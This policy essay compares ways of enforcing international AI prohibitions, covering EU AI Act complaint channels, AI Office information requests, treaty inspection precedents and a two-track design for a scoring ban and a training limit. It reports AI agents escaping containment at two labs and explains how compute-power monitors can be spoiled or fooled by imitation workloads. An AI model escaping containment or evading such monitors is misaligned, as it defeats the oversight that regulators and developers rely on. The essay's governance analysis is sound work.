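The public form on the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* page covers only finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to the page, people should not use the form for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The general right to complain under Article 85 does not help with these breaches either, because those complaints go to the market surveillance authorities, which do not supervise models.

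The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel for complaints about models. Under Article 89(2), only a *downstream provider*, meaning a company whose AI system is built on a general-purpose model, has the right to use it. The company must explain why it qualifies, set out the facts and give its name. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the accused provider can read the file to defend itself, and the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing the case. A small software firm would therefore have to identify itself when accusing the supplier its product depends on.

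People who work with the model providers can use the AI Office's anonymous whistleblower tool instead. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Office to systemic risks.

The victim of an escaped model has no such right unless it is also a downstream provider. Hugging Face, for example, could qualify only through its own products, not through the attack it suffered in July. It could still write to the AI Office, which can start a case on its own initiative, but the Act would not entitle it to have a complaint examined. The drafters seem to have assumed that harm from a model would reach people through a product whose maker or user they could complain about, which is not how the summer's incidents happened.

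#### The first information requests

The AI Office gained its powers over models on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Office prefers to begin with informal talks with providers, called "technical compliance dialogues", and that providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's article gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies received one. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models had to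 answer questions about safety and about 20 had to answer questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Some of the recipients were Chinese.

The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that such a request comes before any formal investigation. A provider that ignores it or gives misleading answers can be fined even if its model is safe. The Office can then evaluate the model directly or through independent experts, under detailed rules that took effect on 10 August.

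In October the Office began looking into the agents that had broken out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the Office had found them insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed in late November that both companies had received requests, and that the panel had supplied some of the questions. The Office asked about every occasion on which a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

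These questions are sensible, but the companies supply the answers. An OPCW inspector can compare a declaration with the plant itself. The AI Office can test a model for dangerous abilities, but it can't learn from a November test how many times the model escaped in July. As of early December, no fine on a model provider was publicly known.

The Office's legal authority to ask is also disputed. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Even if the courts accept this, the law would apply to the laboratory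 only after containment had failed. To enforce a rule against developing self-replicating systems, a regulator would need authority over the laboratory from the start.

The Act also does not cover military uses of AI, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention applies primarily to armies. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, acknowledged the military exclusion.

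The Office also has a small staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety. The organisation Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Virkkunen has said that the models are becoming harder to evaluate.

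### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Inspectors can visit a prison only if they know where it is. In 2002 and 2003 the CIA held prisoners at a secret site in Poland, even though the European committee had the right to enter any place of detention in the country. Journalists and human rights groups exposed the secret prisons in 2005, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Poland in 2014. Inspectors would face the same problem with a hidden data centre, and they would have no former prisoners' accounts to help them find it.

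Chemicals also leave traces. Almost four years after Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish village of Birjinni in August 1988, human rights investigators collected soil there, and a British laboratory found remains of sarin and mustard gas in it. A prohibited training run may leave nothing comparable once the owner has wiped the logs and moved the model, so occasional visits would be a poor main method of verification.

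Andersson Sundén and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. International organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They propose that an AI inspectorate rely mainly on continuous data about electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and visit sites where something looks wrong. They would create a new organisation modelled on the OPCW rather than give the nuclear inspectors extra duties. Their analysis came out of a two-day research event, and counting treaty provisions can't show which methods caught cheats. But their preference for continuous monitoring fits what is known about how quickly a training run can finish.

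Private interviews would probably transfer best to an AI agreement. Prison visitors learn a lot by talking to detainees without a guard present, and inspectors could talk to caseworkers in a welfare office or technicians in a data centre in the same way. The Optional Protocol forbids governments to punish anyone for speaking to the visitors. An AI agreement could copy that rule almost word for word, though it would still be hard to enforce after the inspectors left.

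Recruiting qualified inspectors for AI capability bans would be harder than it is for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW, which has about 100 inspectors, also limits most staff to seven years, so it regularly loses people it has trained. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would lose trained staff to the companies it inspects. Inspectors for use bans are easier to find, since a good investigator of welfare offices needs to know more about benefits law than about chips.

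The rules for AI would also need to be revised more often. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, but its parties did not add chemicals to its lists until 2019, a year after Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. That pace was tolerable because chemical weapons change slowly, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

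## Choosing which parts of the two compliance systems to share

The drafters of an agreement can share some parts of the two compliance systems and keep others separate. For example, they could set up one register of AI systems but send a claimant's complaint and a data centre's power readings to different officials.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) also treats centralisation as a matter of degree. It draws lessons from the history of trade, environmental and other treaties on whether governments should put AI under one international organisation. It does not compare use bans with capability prohibitions, so applying its findings to these two systems is an inference.

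A single organisation tends to be more powerful than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization has so much influence that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Separate treaties can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases. Its parties took decades to correct this. Charities and small governments also struggle to attend many different meetings.

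However, large bodies are slow to set up and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. If a single organisation fails, everything it oversees suffers at once. Powerful states may also reject a comprehensive package when they would have accepted parts of it, a difficulty Cihon, Maas and Kemp raised again in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020). They conclude that one well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation.

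Later writers expect many bodies to govern AI. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), describe AI governance as a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions, and CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* says that hopes of a coherent global system gave way in 2025. Social scoring and large training runs probably do not form a "coherent set of issues" because, although both involve AI, they have few suspects, witnesses or kinds of evidence in common.

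### Risks to the use bans

If a merged inspectorate had a single confidentiality code, it would probably write that code for the most sensitive site it visits. Its reports, like those on prison visits, might then stay secret, leaving a welfare claimant with nothing to show a judge. No AI inspectorate exists, so this is an inference from other treaties. One answer is to give regulators summary data on request and keep details confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests this in its study of how companies that rent out computing power could help regulators. The approach would protect claimants as long as a judge, not the inspectors or the accused government, decides what to release.

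A shared agreement could also widen exemptions. A government that wanted to keep its military data centres closed might demand one national-security clause for the whole agreement, which would also cover a police unit that rates citizens. But a shared agreement could instead narrow exemptions. A training limit achieves little if armies are exempt, so its supporters have a strong reason to resist such clauses. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that future treaties may have to govern even the most sensitive uses of AI by armies and intelligence agencies, and looks for checks that are compatible with secrecy. A government that had accepted such checks on its army would have trouble arguing that a city's welfare software was too secret for a judge. This, too, is only an inference, and it depends on drafters writing a separate exemption clause for each prohibition.

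The monitoring itself is a better-documented concern. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that usage reports, an international chip register and workload monitoring could reveal private information and threaten civil liberties. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an American think tank's view that requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities would conflict with privacy rules. The paper also doubts that monitoring the content of customers' work on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

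Supporters of monitoring reply that it can be confined to very large users. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues that checking the compute behind every AI model would burden industry and collect too much information to be useful. This reply is stronger when the threshold is high. At 40 per cent utilisation and a rental price of $2 an hour per H100, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which few customers spend. But MIRI's draft requires reports from 10^22 FLOP, or about $14,000, which would include many university groups. The draft would also have officials interview AI researchers and track where they work, which raises privacy problems at any compute threshold. An organisation that both did this tracking and enforced the ban on mass surveillance would be poorly placed to criticise its own tracking.

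Governments could also agree to drop a rights case in exchange for access. For example, a council might need a government's consent to visit a data centre in the same month that it has to decide whether that government's police broke the ban on social scoring. Delegates who care more about the data centre might quietly drop the scoring case. Having separate organisations would not rule this out, because the same foreign ministries would instruct the delegates to both. A better safeguard is to have independent judges or experts decide the scoring case, so that the delegates have no vote on it to trade.

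### Risks to the limit on training

Rights bodies often allow years for reports and replies, while a training run can finish in days or weeks. Staff who move between the two kinds of case might handle capability cases too slowly. This is probably the easiest problem to solve, because an agreement can set different deadlines for different breaches. The AI Act already gives member states less time to object in cases about banned practices than in others.

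Persuading the right states to join is harder. A training limit that left out the United States or China would have little value, and a government that expected regular criticism of its surveillance might refuse to sign. Cihon and colleagues note that the states leading in AI may be the most opposed to global rules on it. They see some promise in moving parts of a large agreement into separate treaties, so that powerful states can join at least a few.

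The best counterargument is that a wider agreement can offer every country something it wants. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, worry that the world could otherwise end up with two rival treaties. The United States and its allies might write one on model safety, while China and countries of the Global South wrote another on sharing AI's benefits. A broad agreement could bring the two groups together. But this argument supports adding benefits for poorer countries much more than it supports adding a ban that some governments would see as aimed at them.

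The Helsinki Final Act, which the Soviet Union signed in 1975, is a precedent for combining rights with security. It contained human rights commitments along with the acceptance of Europe's post-war borders that Moscow wanted. Soviet citizens set up a group to monitor the commitments, and the authorities imprisoned many of its members. The Final Act was not legally binding, and nobody could take the Soviet Union to court over it. The case shows that a reluctant power may accept rights commitments as part of a larger deal, but not that it would accept a panel able to rule against it.

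Cheats could also learn from public hearings how to avoid detection. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like from recordings of a chip's electric current, then raises an alarm when the current looks different. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without any sign that something was wrong. An operator who learned at a hearing when inspectors make these recordings could spoil them with only 90 seconds of training.

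Courts have ways to protect secret evidence. In some British cases, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see it on behalf of a person who is not allowed to. This is a real loss for whoever is excluded, but it is easier to justify when a company is contesting a pause in training than when a claimant is contesting the loss of her income. A scoring case would rarely need evidence about chips, so the two prohibitions could have different rules on public hearings.

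### The case for joining them

Some rights advocates put both kinds of prohibition in one document. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, recall that their organisation's early guidelines banned secret profiling and social scoring, and also required operators to shut down systems no longer under human control. They don't discuss whether one body should enforce both rules, but there are practical reasons for partly connecting the two compliance systems.

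**Definitions and registers.** If both compliance systems used the same name and identification number for each developer, operator and AI system, an investigator could quickly find out whether the company behind a city's scoring software also ran a large data centre. Shared rules could also prevent contradictory orders. Inspectors who re-run past work need data centres to keep the original inputs, while privacy regulators want companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Without coordination, one body could order a data centre to keep data that the other orders it to delete. The ozone treaty created a similar conflict between policies when it promoted gases that were bad for the climate.

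**Whistleblowers.** An engineer who notices something wrong may not know which rule it breaks. One office that accepts all reports and gives them the same protection would serve her better. Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous channels, legal support and financial rewards. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. An AI agreement would need a separate reward fund, because a government that breaks a training limit may never pay a fine.

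Complaints made to rights regulators could occasionally give data-centre inspectors useful leads. For example, someone complaining about a scoring system might mention that its supplier has filled a warehouse with chips. Such leads would be rare, but passing them on would take almost no effort. Sending information from inspectors to regulators is riskier, because governments would let inspectors see less if they had to report every unlawful use they came across. *Proving the Negative*, an essay in War on the Rocks, points out that better AI analysis improves detection but also lets inspectors infer more about unrelated matters. It would be reasonable to let regulators pass complaints to inspectors freely, but to require a judge's permission before inspectors share information with regulators.

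**Review of the inspectors.** An inspectorate that can switch off data centres could abuse that power. In June 2026 the US government caused two of America's most capable AI models to be unavailable worldwide for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) uses the episode to argue for intermediate measures. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants a judge to rule on every attempted shutdown, quickly if the danger is imminent, and the government to have to prove its case. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, rejects any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

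Supporters of capability prohibitions often want the opposite burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), reports that the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". The two positions are compatible if they apply to different decisions. The rules could require developers to show that a planned training run is safe enough to approve, and require inspectors who want to stop a run to show that it is probably unlawful.

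A higher compute limit, however, gives judges more time to decide whether to stop a training run. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a site with 10,000 chips would need about a month to break the rule, so a judge could hear both sides within 48 hours and still stop the run. Under MIRI's lower limit, inspectors would often have to act before a judge could hear the case, which the Cato Institute opposes.

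### Could compute records expose mass surveillance?

If records of what chips do could reveal mass surveillance, one monitoring system might serve both prohibitions. The first obstacle is that surveillance can need surprisingly little computation. Suppose a government rates 50 million people once a month, using a language model with ten billion active parameters that reads a 5,000-token file on each person. At two operations per parameter for each token, one round of ratings takes

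2 × 10^10 × 5,000 × 50,000,000 = 5 × 10^21 FLOP

Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could do this in nine days, and MIRI's draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. A simple statistical model running on a laptop could rate the same people.

Reading everyone's messages would take more chips, about 290 running constantly if the same model read 10,000 tokens a day from each of the 50 million people. A chip register could include a cluster of that size, but it would look like one a small company uses to run a chatbot.

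Current research suggests that power readings would not distinguish banned uses from permitted ones either. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes a detector that sorts a chip's work into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy. The monitor that learns from recordings of permitted work caught all 188 episodes of training hidden by alternating it with inference, usually within about three seconds. But its categories of permitted work were reading prompts, generating text and standing idle, and a police model that reads private messages does the same things as a chatbot that answers customers. Neither study tried to tell such uses apart, so the conclusion that the method would fail is a strong inference but untested.

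Detectors can get even the broader categories wrong. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five workloads that only imitated training's pattern of power use, and the detectors classed all five as training. A power meter records when consumption rises and falls, and an operator can produce the same pattern without training anything.

Cloud companies can learn more about a customer's computing than a power meter can show. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that they could probably check a large customer's identity, tell big training runs from inference, and estimate the total compute used. They can't verify the details of the work without looking at the customer's code or data. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests looking for unusual patterns in tasks that are prone to misuse and need a lot of inference, such as searching software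 for security holes. Reading a nation's messages might be another such task, but a large translation service could produce a similar pattern.

The customer's identity may be the most useful part of the record. If a register showed that an interior ministry rented 300 chips, a parliamentary committee would know whom to question, though it would still have to find out what the ministry did with the results.

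*Verification for International AI Governance* describes a more ambitious option, in which countries would build a data centre that they had all inspected and trusted, and use it to run tests on private data that revealed only the result. According to the report, a few years of serious work could make rules on AI development and deployment in data centres verifiable. For a ban on social scoring, though, somebody would have to write a test that recognised a forbidden rating. Even with such a test, a clerk's later decision to cut someone's benefits may leave no trace in the data centre, and the test would miss ratings produced on a laptop.

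### An agreement with both prohibitions

An agreement might have two main articles. One forbids public authorities from rating people on their general conduct and treating them worse because of the rating, and the other forbids anyone from training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements that would start regulating training at levels from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, so this limit is at the permissive end. A limit this high leaves time to involve a judge and exempts small users from monitoring.

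| Function | Share or separate? | Social scoring ban | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Share general terms; separate the prohibited acts | Purpose and effect of a rating | Total training compute |
| Declarations | Share names and identification numbers; separate the rest | Public list of systems that rate people | Confidential register of chips and large runs |
| Standing | Separate | Affected people, unions and charities | Governments and technical staff |
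| Evidence | Separate, with one office for tips | Case files, testimony, software tests | Chip counts, power readings, logs, interviews |
| Confidentiality | Separate | Public findings, with personal details removed | Secret unless a judge orders release |
| Exemptions | Separate | None for rating the general public | None for armies, but less revealing checks at military sites |
| Decision | Separate | National courts, then an independent panel | A judge for pauses, a council of governments for sanctions |
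| Remedy | Separate | Order to stop, fresh decisions, compensation | Pause, closer monitoring, loss of chips |
| Funding | Share the bill; separate the budgets | Guaranteed share | Guaranteed share |

In this arrangement, the two systems share terminology, an office that receives tips and a source of funding, but most decision-making institutions stay separate, so much less is shared than the word "merger" suggests.

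The two systems should bill governments jointly. If they billed separately, a government could pay for the chip inspectors and withhold money from the panel that had criticised its welfare ministry. With a joint bill, it would have to fund both or neither. The agreement should also fix how the money is divided, since the inspectorate will need expensive engineers and could otherwise take the money the panel needs to answer complaints.

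#### A scoring breach

Suppose a city welfare office buys software that it calls a fraud check. The software rates residents on their debts, friends and complaints to the council, and a woman with a low rating loses her benefits.

In a single system built like an arms-control agreement, she could send the inspectors a tip but could not bring a case. If they visited the office and found the rating, they would report in confidence to a council that includes her government, and she might never learn the result. The drafters could fix this by giving her a right to complain, a public hearing and an independent judge, but that would create a second procedure inside the single system.

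With **two tracks under one agreement**, she complains to the national regulator, which finds that the software is missing from the public list. The omission is a breach in itself and gives a court reason to doubt the city's account. If the court rules that the rating is a social score, the office has to decide her claim again without it. If the national courts refuse to hear her, she can go to the international panel.

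Two separate systems would treat her the same way if her government had joined the treaty on scoring, but it might have joined only the treaty on training.

#### A training breach

Suppose a company with 20,000 chips tells inspectors it is using them to answer users' questions, but starts a prohibited training run. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run will cross the limit in just over two weeks. On the second day, power readings at the site start to look like those of a training run, and an engineer there becomes suspicious.

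A single system could stop the training run if its staff acted as urgently as arms inspectors do. If they instead followed the procedure for a welfare complaint and gave the company a month to reply in writing, the model would be finished before they read the reply.

With **two tracks**, the technical staff ask for an explanation at once and interview people at the site. The engineer reports her suspicion to the tip office, which forwards it the same day. On day four, the staff have enough evidence for a judge to order a pause, when the run is only about a quarter of the way to the limit. The company can contest the order within days and claim compensation if the inspectors were wrong.

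Two separate systems could act just as fast. But the engineer might write to the wrong organisation, and secrecy rules could stop it from forwarding her report. The training treaty would also need its own judge to review the inspectors. Drafters could provide one, so the need for review is a weaker argument for a joint agreement than it first appears.

#### Who would join

The two-track design does best in both examples, but both assume that the same governments join under every design. Villalobos and Maas describe a common way to build such an agreement. States first sign a *framework convention* with general duties, then negotiate *protocols* with the details. Some states may sign the convention but refuse the protocols. Protocols can also take years to come into force. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it, although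 the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after its parent convention. Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend putting specific duties in the convention itself wherever states already agree, along with a list of protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates.

The duties in a framework convention bind each party regardless of what the others do. This suits a ban on social scoring, but a limit on AI training relies on reciprocity, so the training track would need its own rules on when a party may suspend its duties.

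The United States or China might stay out if both tracks were compulsory. Letting governments choose one track would in practice split the agreement into two treaties with a shared secretariat. A training limit would fail unless both countries joined, so its supporters should accept separate treaties if that is the only way to include them. Separation would weaken the scoring ban less than it might seem, because a government that stays out because it objects to the scoring panel would probably have ignored the panel's rulings anyway.
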